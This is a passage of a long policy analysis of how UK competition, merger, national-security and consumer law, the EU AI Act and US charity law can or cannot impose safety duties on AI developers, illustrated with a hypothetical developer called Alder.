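The CMA designated Google as having strategic market status in general search and search advertising on 10 October 2025. Google handled more than 90% of UK searches, even when the CMA counted questions put to AI tools that draw on search results. According to News Anyway's *CMA weighs responses on Google search choice screens* (2026), the designation covers AI Overviews, the generated summaries in Google's search results, and AI Mode, which answers questions in a conversation. The CMA left out the Gemini assistant because it was unsure how the market would develop, and said it would keep the exclusion under review. Whether the regime covers Google's AI therefore depends on the product that uses it.

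In June 2026 the CMA imposed three conduct requirements on Google search. On 3 June it required Google to let publishers stop their content from powering its AI features. On 17 June it required Google to rank search results fairly and to let users move their search data to authorised third parties. Telecompaper's *CMA imposes new fair ranking, data portability requirements on Google Search* mentions rewards platforms as an example of these third parties. A fourth rule, on how Google offers people a choice of search services, was still a proposal in early November. OpenAI was among the companies that responded to the consultation on it.

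The publisher requirement shows that the CMA can regulate an AI feature directly. It gives publishers control over their work but does not require Google to check whether its AI summaries are true. The ranking requirement is a more useful precedent for safety because it requires Google to be more open about how its rankings work. A developer could face a similar duty to explain to users how its model behaves.

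The CMA designated Apple and Google as having strategic market status in mobile platforms on 22 October 2025. Google's designation covers Android, the Play Store and the Chrome browser, according to News Anyway's *CMA adds Katie Kapernaros to Google mobile subcommittee, replacing Martin Coleman* (2026). The CMA thought AI was unlikely to remove either company's market power within five years. It accepted voluntary commitments on the review and ranking of apps instead of imposing conduct requirements. It has since consulted on a formal rule that would let app developers direct customers to other ways of paying.

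### Microsoft and the questions about Copilot

On 16 October 2026 the CMA proposed to designate Microsoft as having strategic market status in business software. The case covers personal computer operating systems, productivity software, security software, server operating systems and databases. The CMA would treat all five as a single digital activity because organisations combine them to run a workplace. The CMA says about 20 million people in the UK use Microsoft's business software each month.

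In May the CMA had not decided how far the case should cover Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. Legal 500's *The CMA Turns To Enterprise Software* (2026) says the proposed decision includes the Microsoft 365 Copilot family. The CMA was not persuaded that AI would erode Microsoft's power within five years. An anonymous provider of AI services (2026) supported the investigation, citing an estimate by the research firm Gartner that Microsoft 365 had 77% of the market for online workplace software. Microsoft disagrees with the CMA and told the press that all its products, including Copilot, worked alongside competing services, according to The Indian Express's *UK competition regulator targets Microsoft’s business software grip*.

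The CMA wants to know whether customers can freely choose other AI tools and whether rival developers can compete with Copilot on equal terms. Customers have complained about the price of Copilot licences and doubt that the product is worth it. Rival developers told the CMA that having a technical connection to Microsoft's software matters less than whether it gives them the same access as Microsoft's own products. Possible remedies include equal access to data and functions, rules on default settings, notice before Microsoft changes a technical connection, and the sale of office software without Copilot.

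Equal access could create a security problem. If Microsoft had to let every rival assistant read a company's emails and files as freely as Copilot does, a badly built assistant might leak them. The CMA has asked how any rule could balance openness with security, privacy and reliability. One option would be to let Microsoft refuse access to assistants that failed a published security test. This is the kind of safeguard suggested by Google's settlement over Chrome, but it would apply only to Microsoft's competitors, not to Copilot.

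Microsoft could also raise security as a defence if the CMA accused it of breaching such a rule. The Act exempts conduct if its benefits to users outweigh the harm to competition, it is proportionate, the benefits could not be achieved any other way, and effective competition survives. The CMA expects clear and compelling evidence. Evidence of a genuine security flaw might meet that standard, but a general warning about the dangers of AI would not.

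Even without a conduct requirement, designation would oblige a company to report some AI partnerships to the CMA before completing them. Broadly, the duty applies when a deal takes the company's holding in a business with UK connections across 15%, 25% or 50% and the company has paid at least £25 million in total. Google is already subject to this duty. The duty would give the CMA early notice of an investment like Microsoft's in OpenAI, so the four-month limit would be less of a problem. But it would not have covered Microsoft's deal with Inflection, in which Microsoft bought no shares, and it does not widen the CMA's power to block deals.

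The consultation has closed, and the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) gives 13 February 2027 as the deadline for a final decision. Any conduct requirement would come later. The case concerns software for organisations, so the CMA could not use it to protect people who use Copilot at home.

### Why the cloud inquiry produced no designation

Amazon and Microsoft supply much of the computing power that AI developers depend on, so a designation in cloud services would bring the CMA closer to the partnerships. An independent CMA inquiry group recommended one in July 2025, after a 21-month market investigation. UK customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024, and Amazon and Microsoft each had about a third of the market, according to NDTV Profit's *Amazon, Microsoft Must Face Tougher UK Antitrust Probe, CMA Says*. Google came third with 5% to 10%.

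The group found that customers rarely changed provider. Egress fees, which providers charge for moving data out of their clouds, made switching expensive, and technical differences made it difficult. Microsoft also charged Amazon and Google more for its business software than it charged customers who used the same software on its own cloud. The group could have imposed remedies itself, but it recommended that the CMA's board open SMS investigations into Microsoft and Amazon, because rules under the digital markets regime could adapt over time. City AM's *Big tech hits back as CMA flags ‘harmful’ cloud dominance* reported that the group thought AI's effect on cloud competition was still limited but would grow.

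On 31 March 2026 the board decided not to open those investigations for the time being. After talks with the CMA, both companies had announced lower egress fees and better connections between clouds. The board thought a case on Microsoft's business software would deal with the remaining problem, the price of Microsoft's software on rival clouds. Slaughter and May's *Cloud remains central to CMA’s approach as it announces investigation* lists the government's emphasis on economic growth as a factor in the decision.

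The companies have kept at least some of their promises. By October they had begun linking their data centres with those of rivals, starting with Google, and had abolished data transfer fees for customers who switched provider. The CMA still wanted more from them, and its *Business software and cloud services* (2026) records that in November it asked cloud developers for evidence about managing users' identities across clouds and about Kubernetes, a system for running software on many machines. The CMA has kept the possibility of an SMS investigation open and plans another update in spring 2027, so Microsoft overstated the decision when it welcomed what it called the CMA's acknowledgement that its position in cloud services did not justify designation.

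Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* (2026) criticises the CMA's board for relying on voluntary changes. Without a designation, other companies have no formal right to take part and the CMA has no statutory means to enforce the promises. If the promises fail, it will have to begin a nine-month investigation just when delay could do most harm. A safety promise obtained this way would be equally weak. If Amazon promised to check the identity of anyone who rented enough computing power to train a very large model, and later stopped, the CMA could not fine it for breaking the promise.

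The threat behind such a promise might also be improper, as in *Congreve*, because the identity checks would be unrelated to the practices that the inquiry had found harmful to competition. Alex Stratakis of the law firm Pinsent Masons says the informal approach was arguably possible only because the CMA had engaged extensively with the companies during the market investigation. The CMA has carried out no comparable investigation of AI developers.

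### A requirement for independent testing before release

Suppose the CMA has designated Alder, the imaginary developer, for an AI assistant that banks, hospitals and members of the public use. Someone at the CMA drafts this requirement:

> Alder must not release a new model in the UK until an independent evaluator has tested whether it gives substantial help with making biological weapons, and Alder has fixed any serious fault that the evaluator finds.

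The CMA assesses a conduct requirement by identifying its aim, looking for a permitted type that would achieve it, and considering whether the requirement is proportionate. The draft has a problem at the first step, because none of the three objectives is to protect the public from weapons. Each objective concerns people's dealings with the company. The CMA might argue that nearly everyone in the UK is a potential user of Alder's assistant, including the people a pathogen might kill, but someone who dies because a stranger misused the assistant has not received unfair terms, lost a choice between services or lacked information needed to use one.

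The CMA could instead argue that the tests would inform users about the assistant, since some customers might want to know the results. That aim fits the trust and transparency objective, and the permitted type of requirement would be the duty to give clear and accurate information. But publishing the results would inform users without holding back the model, so the ban on release would be disproportionate.

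The duty to give notice of changes comes a little closer to a waiting period. If a hospital has built its records system around Alder's current model, the CMA could make Alder give 60 days' notice before replacing that model. Outside evaluators might use the time to examine the new model if Alder gave them access, but the notice rule would not entitle them to access or allow them to stop the replacement.

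A narrower draft has a better chance. The CMA could require Alder to commission independent tests of how often a new model makes serious errors on the tasks Alder sells it for, and to publish the results. A hospital deciding whether to use the model to summarise patients' records needs that information. Alder would object that a duty to provide information covers only what it already knows, not research it would have to pay for. The CMA could reply that Alder cannot give accurate information about reliability that it has never measured. That reply is strongest if Alder advertises the model as reliable.

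Proportionality would then depend on how the requirement's cost compared with its benefits. Suppose the independent tests cost £3 million and Alder has 200 large customers, each of which would otherwise spend £50,000 on testing the model itself. The customers would save £10 million in total, so the requirement would be easy to defend even before the CMA counted any errors avoided. If only ten customers would have run their own tests, the saving would fall to £500,000, and the CMA would need evidence that the published results would prevent costly mistakes.

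Ministers could remove the doubt about this narrower draft by adding testing to the list in section 20, but that would not fix the original draft, which would still lack an objective.

### A duty to tell users about known failures

The other requirement is more modest:

> Alder must tell users in plain language about any serious failure likely to affect their use of the assistant, within seven days of confirming the failure.

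Suppose Alder discovers that the assistant sometimes drops the decimal point when it reads drug doses from a scanned table, so that 2.5 milligrams becomes 25. A hospital needs to know this to decide whether to use the assistant for prescriptions. The requirement therefore clearly serves trust and transparency, and is clearly of a permitted type because it obliges Alder to give relevant and accurate information about the designated activity. Alder already has the information, so the burden is small compared with the possible harm.

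The draft covers only serious failures because users would stop reading the notices if Alder had to report every odd answer. Some notices could also help attackers. If Alder finds a phrase that makes the assistant reveal other users' files, it should warn users that the function is unsafe but withhold the phrase until it has fixed the fault. The CMA could allow that delay in the requirement.

A duty to report known failures also gives a company a reason not to look for them. The CMA could reduce this incentive by making Alder publicly list the main tests it has run on each model, who carried them out and which risks it has not tested. This would still be information about the service. If enough customers cared about misuse testing, the list could cover pathogen tests too, though the CMA could not require Alder to run them.

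| | Test for weapons risks before release | Publish independent reliability tests | Report known failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | None | Trust and transparency | Trust and transparency |
| Permitted type | None | Information, if this can include new tests | Information |
| Proportionality | Fails, because publishing the results would inform users | Depends on cost and users' needs | Likely to pass |
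| Result | Unlawful | Arguable | Survives |

The surviving requirement resembles the transparency principle in the CMA's foundation model papers, except that it would be binding. It would also go further than a ban on misleading statements, because Alder would have to disclose bad news about the assistant even if it had made no claims about it.

### Whether the CMA could designate OpenAI or Anthropic

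So far the CMA has pursued large companies that put AI into products they already dominate. To impose either requirement on a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, it would have to designate the developer itself.

The turnover condition is probably no longer a serious obstacle. The £25 billion threshold is about $34 billion at the exchange rate the CMA used for Microsoft. Axios, in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026), and Reuters, in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026), reported figures around twice as high. Both relied on unnamed sources, and neither figure is turnover. A run rate is a company's recent revenue, often a single month's, projected over a year. Turnover under the Act is revenue over an actual 12-month period, either the latest one the CMA can estimate or the one before it if revenue was higher then.

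A fast-growing company's run rate can be above the threshold while its turnover is still well below it. A developer that earned $1 billion a month for nine months, then $3 billion, $4 billion and $5 billion in the next three, would end the year with a run rate of $60 billion but turnover of $21 billion. If it kept earning $5 billion a month, its turnover would pass the global threshold of £25 billion (about $34 billion) within about four months. It could qualify sooner on its UK turnover, because a company that earns more than 4% of its revenue in the UK will reach £1 billion there before it reaches £25 billion worldwide.

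Market power is much harder to establish. The case is stronger for OpenAI than for Anthropic, because ChatGPT had a large share of the UK chatbot visits that the CMA counted in the Inflection case. But a large share at one moment does not show that market power will last for five years, and Google, Anthropic and others have released strong competing models since then. The CMA cited uncertainty about how the market was developing when it left Gemini out of Google's designation, and the same uncertainty would make it difficult to designate OpenAI for ChatGPT. To designate Anthropic, the CMA would first have to find an activity in which Anthropic, rather than one of its larger rivals, held lasting power.

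Strategic significance would be easier to show, because many other businesses build products on these companies' models. But the CMA needs both conditions, and for now it tends to treat AI developers as challengers that the regime should help. The search and Microsoft cases are partly meant to give rival AI services a fair chance against entrenched companies. If those cases succeed, OpenAI and Anthropic may gain customers, and one of them could eventually become powerful enough to be designated itself.

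Even then, a developer might not face its first requirement until about 17 months after the CMA opened a case. The CMA has up to nine months to investigate, and it imposed its first requirement on Google almost eight months after designating it. In that time, the developer would probably have replaced the model that caused the concern, so the CMA would have to write the requirement to cover the service and whatever model runs it.

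## Legal powers that can name safety as their purpose

Competition powers can't require Alder's pathogen tests, because the tests protect people who are neither Alder's customers nor its rivals. Some other laws let officials consider safety directly. UK ministers can intervene in certain mergers on public interest grounds, and in a wider range of deals to protect national security. The CMA can act against false claims about safety. The European Commission enforces a statute written for AI. In 2025, two American attorneys general used charity law to obtain safety terms from OpenAI.

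### Public interest intervention in UK mergers

The *Enterprise Act 2002* gave most merger decisions to independent authorities but let ministers intervene on grounds listed in section 58. Most of these grounds concern news and broadcasting, such as the need for enough different owners and viewpoints. The others are the stability of the financial system and the country's ability to deal with public health emergencies. National security was also on the list until January 2022, when it moved to a separate Act.

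A minister starts the process by giving the CMA an intervention notice. The CMA reports on whether the deal is a relevant merger situation and whether it may lessen competition. In media cases, the communications regulator, Ofcom, reports on the public interest. The minister can then send the deal to an independent CMA group for a full investigation, even if the CMA expects no harm to competition. The group normally has 24 weeks to report. If it finds that the merger is likely to operate against the public interest, the minister decides whether to agree and what action to take.

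Under section 55 of the *Enterprise Act 2002*, the minister may remedy any effects adverse to the public interest that result from the merger, whereas in an ordinary case the CMA may remedy only harm that results from the loss of competition. Suppose a cloud company bought Alder, and its managers scrapped the pathogen tests. If safety were a listed ground, the minister could require Alder to keep the tests, because scrapping them would be an effect of the merger.

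The minister could also consider the danger created when a buyer gives a developer ten times as much computing power, but could not act on dangers that existed before the deal. If Alder had never tested its models for pathogen risks, the minister could demand tests only by showing that the merger had made those models more dangerous.

### Could ministers add an AI safety ground?

Ministers can add a ground to section 58 by order, and the section does not restrict what the ground can cover. They can do so during a live case, because section 42, in *Part 3 Mergers*, lets a minister give notice on a ground that is not listed but "ought to be so specified". Parliament must approve the order within 28 sitting days of the minister making it. If the ground is not final 24 weeks after the notice, the minister and the CMA must disregard it.

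In 2008, when Lloyds TSB agreed to rescue HBOS, a bank close to collapse, the government issued a notice to intervene in the merger on a new ground, financial stability. Parliament approved the new ground that October. The business secretary then allowed the merger, although the Office of Fair Trading had found that it might substantially lessen competition. Ministers added a public health ground in 2020, and in 2025 they widened the media grounds to include online news, following the *Consultation on updating the media mergers regime*.

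No minister appears to have proposed an AI safety ground. The closest suggestion came in March 2024, when a member of the House of Lords proposed extending the media grounds to search engines and services that carry users' posts. Parallel Parliament's *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Bill Debate* (2024) records that the aim was to protect free expression and diverse ownership. Section 58 still contains no such ground.

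The HBOS case shows that a new ground can also help companies to merge. Two leading developers might argue that merging would end a dangerous race between them and give them time for more testing. The Act treats a loss of competition as contrary to the public interest unless a relevant ground justifies it, and a safety ground could do so. An order can specify a ground for a particular purpose, so ministers could try to make safety count only against a merger. Otherwise they would have to decide whether one larger developer was safer than two smaller ones.

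This route would answer Vickers's objection that unelected specialists have no mandate to weigh competition against other aims, because an elected minister would decide on a ground that Parliament had approved. It would not supply the missing expertise, since no body has a duty to report on AI like the one Ofcom has in media cases. The government could ask its AI Security Institute for advice, but the institute would have no formal role in the process.

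The deal must still be a relevant merger situation, and the minister must accept the CMA's decision on that point. A safety ground would therefore have made no difference to the four AI partnerships that the CMA could not review. The CMA could review Microsoft's deal with Inflection, so a minister who gave notice before the CMA cleared it could have ordered a full investigation of its effect on safety, even though the CMA saw little threat to competition.

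A special procedure covers some newspaper and broadcasting mergers that miss the usual thresholds, but it still requires one company to gain control or material influence over another, and it does not cover AI developers. Ministers have, however, lowered the turnover threshold for AI companies before, setting it at £1 million from July 2020 until January 2022 so that they could intervene on national security grounds. A threshold that low might have covered Amazon's investment in Anthropic. It would have made no difference for Microsoft and OpenAI, because Microsoft had not gained a new level of control.

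The government did not intend to use the 2020 rules against products generally available to consumers. The law firm Charles Russell Speechlys cites voice-controlled virtual AI assistants as an example. This exclusion was reasonable for the assistants of 2020, but the public now uses chatbots built on some of the most capable models. The same exclusion today would leave out many of the systems that safety researchers worry about.

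### What Paramount promised

The most recent use of the public interest power produced binding promises without a formal intervention. In February 2026 Paramount Skydance, which owns Channel 5 and Nickelodeon, agreed to buy Warner Bros. Discovery, which owns CNN International and Cartoon Network, in a $110 billion deal. On 30 June Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, told Paramount that she was minded to intervene. Her department's letter, DCMS's *Proposed acquisition of Warner Bros Discovery by Paramount Skydance Corporation* (2026), gave two grounds. The first, the need for a range of views in news, was already a listed ground. The second was new and would have extended the rule on diverse ownership to on-demand services such as HBO Max.

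The trade publication IBC reported that Nandy justified the new ground by saying Parliament had drafted the law when people mostly watched scheduled channels. A minister could say much the same about AI, which hardly anyone had in mind when Parliament wrote the list.

Sandle's *Analysis-Britain's Paramount-Warner review may be aimed at commitments, not a veto* reports that lawyers and media advisers thought Nandy had a limited case for intervening. But delay would have been expensive, because Paramount had promised Warner's shareholders about $650 million for every quarter the deal remained unfinished after September. Paramount's chief executive sent written assurances within three days. On 5 August the company turned them into a legally binding deed, and DCMS confirmed that Nandy would not intervene. NewscastStudio's *U.K. clears Paramount-Warner Bros. Discovery deal after media safeguards*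 (2026) reports that the CMA separately cleared the deal because it raised no competition concerns. The CMA therefore had no basis for seeking promises, as Nandy had done.

The terms of Paramount's *Deed of Covenant and Undertaking* (2026) suggest what a similar bargain with an AI developer might contain.

| | Paramount's deed | A possible AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Five years for most promises, and until the end of 2034 for Channel 5 and its news | Outside testing of every new model for five years |
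| Measurable minimum | At least 600 hours a year of UK-made children's programmes on Channel 5 | At least four weeks of testing before each release |
| Supervision | The minister may appoint a monitor, and Paramount reports on its compliance every year | The government appoints an evaluator, and the developer reports its results |
| Enforcement | The minister can ask a court to order compliance | A court could order the developer to delay a release |
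| Exit | Paramount may suspend promises where a serious downturn in its UK business makes this necessary | A developer in financial trouble could suspend testing |

Some of the clauses are weaker than they seem. Paramount states that "as of the date of this Deed" it has no plans for material changes to Warner's UK services. If it changed its mind a month later, the minister would struggle to prove a breach. A developer's declaration that it had no current plans to drop its pathogen tests would be similarly weak. The minister's right to demand information also lasts only five years, although the promises about Channel 5 News continue until 2034.

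The deed is a private legal promise to the minister, separate from the undertakings that the Enterprise Act provides for after an intervention notice. Nandy therefore did not have to show that each term met a statutory test. Under *Congreve*, she still could not lawfully have used the threat of intervention for an unrelated purpose. Most of the terms match the concerns in her letter. The promise of 20 extra hours of drama a year is harder to connect to them, since her grounds were who owns the channels and how many different viewpoints appear in the news. If Paramount had also owned an AI developer, a promise to test its models would have had no connection to those grounds.

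A formal intervention gives a minister less freedom to bargain. On 12 February 2026, Secretary of State Lisa Nandy intervened in the proposed purchase of the *Telegraph* by the owner of the *Daily Mail* (DCMS, *Public Interest Intervention Notice issued by Secretary of State Lisa Nandy*, 2026). She asked the CMA and Ofcom to report by 10 June. She told the UK Parliament that her role was quasi-judicial, which means she must decide on the evidence through a fair procedure.

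### National security powers over acquisitions

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers review deals without several of the limits in merger law. It took effect in January 2022 and has no turnover or share-of-supply test. Ministers can call in a deal that gives someone material influence over a company, or that takes their holding above 25%, 50% or 75%. A foreign company is covered if it operates in the UK or supplies customers there. Ministers have up to five years after a deal to call it in, but only six months once they know about it.

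The 2021 Act also covers assets, including software and technical knowledge. The government used it in July 2022 to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. When the CMA reviewed Microsoft's deal with Inflection, it had to explain why a group of employees was an enterprise. Under the 2021 Act, Microsoft's licence to Inflection's technology could have been enough for ministers to examine the deal, because Inflection used the technology to serve people in the UK.

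Companies in 17 sensitive sectors must get approval before they complete certain deals. AI is one of them, but the 2021 regulations limited it to work on identifying or tracking people, objects and events, on advanced robotics and on cyber security. A developer of general-purpose models may be covered because its models can do some of these things. If it is not, ministers can still call in the deal.

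Ministers can impose conditions only if they find that the deal creates a risk to national security and reasonably consider the conditions necessary and proportionate. They do not have to find that the deal would harm competition. A buyer that breaks the conditions risks a fine of up to 5% of its worldwide turnover or £10 million, whichever is higher.

The government had published five final orders in 2026 by early July, according to Mondaq's *UK Merger Control Developments March On in the First Half of 2026* (2026). It blocked a partly state-owned Chinese company from buying a supplier of emergency communications systems. It allowed the other four deals with conditions, although those buyers all came from the UK or friendly countries. The buyers of Manx Telecom had to set up a cyber security group inside the company. The British buyer of Plessey Semiconductors, which develops displays and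 optical computing technology, had to notify the government of certain business decisions.

These conditions require continuing supervision of a company's behaviour, which the CMA is reluctant to take on. If an investor gained material influence over Alder, ministers could follow these precedents and require Alder to protect its models from theft and to tell the government before sharing them with certain partners. Compulsory testing for weapons risks would go further than anything in the 2026 orders that Mondaq describes, but it would fit the Act's purpose if the investment had increased the risk, for example by paying for a much more capable model.

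The courts are likely to give ministers considerable latitude. In 2024 the High Court rejected a challenge by the investment company LetterOne, which the government had ordered to sell Upp, a small broadband provider. The judge deferred heavily to the government's assessment of the security risk. According to Mondaq, the government's idea of national security is expanding to include supply chains and technological leadership. A broader idea would make it easier to cover dangerous AI capabilities, but it would also make decisions somewhat less predictable for investors.

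Ministers cannot use the Act to call in deals completed before 12 November 2020, which excludes the material influence Microsoft gained over OpenAI in 2019. They might have had a new opportunity in October 2025, when Microsoft received about 27% of the restructured company, if that took its stake above 25% for the first time. The government does not appear to have made an order about the 2025 deal, and the six months have passed.

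National security is also narrower than safety. It plainly covers an attack on a power grid or help with a biological weapon, but probably not a model that gives hospitals the wrong drug doses, unless the failure is very widespread. Ministers also have no transaction to call in if a developer trains a dangerous model without selling shares or assets.

### False claims about safety

Consumer law applies whether or not companies have made a deal. Since April 2025 the CMA has been able to enforce it without going to court, and it can order redress and impose fines. A misleading statement is generally unlawful if it is likely to change an average consumer's decision about a product. The law bans some claims regardless of their effect on consumers' decisions, including false claims that a public body has approved a product. Alder would break that rule by falsely advertising that the AI Security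 Institute had approved its assistant.

Suppose Alder advertises that it tests every model for dangerous capabilities before release, but skips the pathogen tests for its newest one. The CMA could treat the claim as misleading if it was likely to influence people choosing an assistant. Parents, for example, might well prefer a company that appeared to take such risks seriously. The CMA could then order Alder to stop making the claim and to set up checks to prevent similar ones.

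Alder could comply by running the tests or, at almost no cost, by deleting the sentence from its website. Consumer law makes developers' statements more reliable, but it also gives cautious lawyers a reason to advise developers to say less. The law protects individuals who buy for personal use, so a false statement made only to banks would fall under separate rules on business advertising.

Italy's competition authority also enforces consumer law, and has already used it to obtain commitments from an AI developer. In June 2025 it opened a case against the Chinese company DeepSeek for failing to warn users clearly enough that its chatbot could produce false information. DeepSeek offered to display clearer warnings, including in Italian, and to work on reducing the errors. In January 2026 the authority announced that it had made these commitments binding, without finding that DeepSeek had broken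 the law.

DeepSeek's promise to reduce errors goes beyond a warning because it concerns how the model behaves. But the authority accepted that DeepSeek could not eliminate false answers, and the settlement mainly informed users. The CMA could seek similar promises from a developer in the UK without giving it strategic market status. The chatbot's users would still be the people who benefit, since a warning beneath the chat window does not help someone harmed by what another user has learned from the chatbot.

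### Safety commitments under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act deals with that kind of harm directly by imposing duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for what the CMA calls foundation models. The strictest duties apply to models with systemic risk, which includes the risk of serious harm to public health, safety, public security or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model may pose such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) calculations.

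Providers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents to the Commission. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026.

Article 92 now lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The Commission can demand access to the model through the provider's ordinary interface or by other technical means, including access to the source code. It may use this power to check compliance with the Act when the provider's documents are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its panel of scientific experts.

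If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can require the provider to reduce the risk. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Providers that break the rules or refuse access risk fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act also contains a settlement procedure much like the one in competition law. Before ordering measures, the Commission can hold talks with the provider. Under Article 93, if the provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission may make them binding and close the matter. For example, Alder could offer to have outside experts test each new model for pathogen risks, and the Commission could make that commitment binding. The Commission would not have to define a market or connect the risk to a loss of competition, and Alder would not have to be dominant or involved in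 a merger.

These powers also have limits. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. The duties generally apply only if the provider places the model on the EU market, so they may not cover a model that a developer uses only for its own research. That gap is significant if companies keep the most capable systems in-house for months before release. The maximum fine is also less than a third of the 10% that the Commission can impose in an antitrust case.

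The UK has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act. The AI Security Institute tests frontier models by agreement with developers, which can refuse access or limit what it tests. British users may still benefit from the EU rules, because a developer that fixes a dangerous fault for its European customers will usually sell the same model in the UK. But the CMA and the institute cannot use the AI Act to demand test results, and they have no say in which commitments the Commission accepts.

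### What charity law obtained from OpenAI

In 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California had authority over OpenAI because it had begun as a charity. Its founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit whose stated mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. An American nonprofit must use its assets for its charitable purpose, and state attorneys general can go to court to protect that purpose. OpenAI's nonprofit was incorporated in Delaware and had its headquarters in California. The two attorneys general had no AI statute to rely on, and they did not use competition law.

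In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would end the nonprofit's control of the business. It abandoned that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general and others. In October both attorneys general agreed not to oppose a revised version in return for commitments.

Under these terms, the nonprofit keeps the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. On questions of safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board oversees the company's safety work. It can require precautions and can stop a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI must also give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

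A competition authority could not have justified these terms in the same way. In its OpenAI inquiry, the CMA could examine only Microsoft's control and its effect on competition. The attorneys general could examine whether the people in charge would still pursue the mission after the restructuring. Requiring directors to disregard shareholders' profits when deciding whether a model is safe directly addresses that concern, but it would be a strange remedy for a loss of competition.

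OpenAI's mission also determined whom the attorneys general could protect. OpenAI had named humanity as its beneficiary, and that includes a bystander harmed by someone else's misuse of a model. Its founding documents gave the attorneys general the safety purpose that competition statutes lack.

The terms govern who makes decisions and on what basis. They do not specify any test for biological weapons, or how dangerous a model must be before the committee stops its release. Their effect therefore depends heavily on the committee's independence. When the restructuring took effect, most of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board, though OpenAI agreed that after a year at least two would not.

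Few other developers have given regulators the same opening. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, but it did not begin as a charity. In Delaware, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to make such a company's directors consider its public purpose. Google and Microsoft are ordinary commercial companies, so an attorney general has no charitable mission to protect when those companies decide how to test a model.

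## How much bargaining pressure the authorities can exert

The attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained terms from OpenAI without having to sue. A competition inquiry can work similarly, because a company may change a deal to satisfy officials long before they reach a decision. Microsoft and OpenAI changed their partnership several times during the CMA's fifteen-month review. But a company under investigation has most reason to change whatever the authority is assessing, which in this case was Microsoft's control over OpenAI.

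### An observer seat, new investors and a looser contract

Microsoft gained the right to send a non-voting observer to OpenAI's board in December 2023, the month the CMA invited comments on the partnership. It gave up the seat in July 2024. In its letter, quoted in ABC News' *Microsoft quits OpenAI board seat as antitrust scrutiny of artificial intelligence pacts*, Microsoft cited "significant progress by the newly formed board" and said the role was no longer necessary. At the same time, Apple dropped its plan for a similar role, according to Bass (2024), and OpenAI said it would have no observers.

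OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors in October 2024 and arranged that year to borrow up to $4.4 billion from banks, so it no longer had to rely on Microsoft alone. The CMA put OpenAI's 2024 revenue at about $3.5 billion.

The largest change came on 21 January 2025, when Microsoft announced that it would no longer be the exclusive supplier of OpenAI's new computing capacity. It kept a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer Microsoft the business first and could go elsewhere for whatever Microsoft did not supply. Microsoft also let OpenAI build extra capacity with other companies, mainly for research and training. This allowed for Stargate, a data-centre venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX, which planned to spend an initial $100 billion. Microsoft remained the only company allowed to run OpenAI's API, which other businesses use to build OpenAI's models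 into their own software.

None of these changes was a safety measure. When the observers left, OpenAI said it would instead hold regular meetings with partners and investors, partly to collaborate more on safety and security, but it set no tests or deadlines. In August 2024 it appointed Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who studies AI safety, to its board. Nothing in the CMA's decision suggests that the CMA asked for either step. The new computing terms mainly helped OpenAI train larger models, which worries many safety researchers.

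### The inquiry or the shortage of chips?

The law firm Macfarlanes says in *Open and shut?* that the partnership changed during the investigation and "potentially even in response to" it. The most likely example is Microsoft giving up its observer seat. An observer can attend meetings but not vote, so Microsoft lost little by leaving, and the seat had made it look more influential than it wanted to. Alex Haffner, a competition lawyer at the firm Fladgate, told ABC News it was "not hard to conclude" that regulatory scrutiny had heavily influenced the decision.

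Even if Haffner is right, the CMA was not solely responsible, because the European Commission and the US Federal Trade Commission were also looking at the partnership. Microsoft's stated reason does not explain Apple's withdrawal, since Apple had not spent eight months watching the new board improve. Apple may also have feared regulators, or OpenAI may have decided that it wanted no observers.

The inquiry probably had little to do with the new investment, because OpenAI was spending heavily and would have needed the money anyway.

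It is harder to explain why the companies changed the computing terms. The CMA wrote that they did so "in light of OpenAI's demand for compute", and the terms they kept support that account. The CMA feared that Microsoft could keep OpenAI's models away from rival cloud companies. Microsoft kept the API exclusivity, which did that, and gave way on the terms that limited OpenAI's supply of chips for training. If it had wanted to reassure the CMA about competition, it would have given up the API exclusivity first.

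The CMA never reached the question of harm because it was still deciding whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI. OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft's computers was some of the strongest evidence that it did. On 13 January, eight days before the public announcement, Microsoft told the CMA that it was no longer OpenAI's exclusive supplier "in practice". The CMA's footnotes cite answers from October 2024 as a source for the new terms, so the companies had evidently been discussing them for months. Microsoft used the change in its defence, though that does not prove it made the change for that purpose.

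The need for chips probably ended the exclusivity, while the inquiry may have affected the timing or how much Microsoft conceded. The inquiry may also have helped OpenAI in the negotiations. In autumn 2024 OpenAI told the CMA that Microsoft had an incentive to use one of its investor rights to gain more influence through the planned restructuring. A developer that can complain to a competition authority has some leverage in negotiations with a much larger partner. It can use the independence it gains to be more careful or to move faster.

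The pressure on Microsoft was clearly limited. No rule required the company to pause its investment in OpenAI during the inquiry, and it invested another substantial sum ten months in.

### Why the CMA could reshape the Activision deal

Microsoft had faced a much more serious threat from the CMA before. In 2022 it agreed to buy Activision Blizzard, which makes the *Call of Duty* games, for about $69 billion. The CMA blocked the purchase in April 2023 because it expected Microsoft to keep Activision's games off rival cloud gaming services, which run games on remote computers and stream them to players. The CMA estimated that Microsoft already had 60% to 70% of cloud gaming worldwide.

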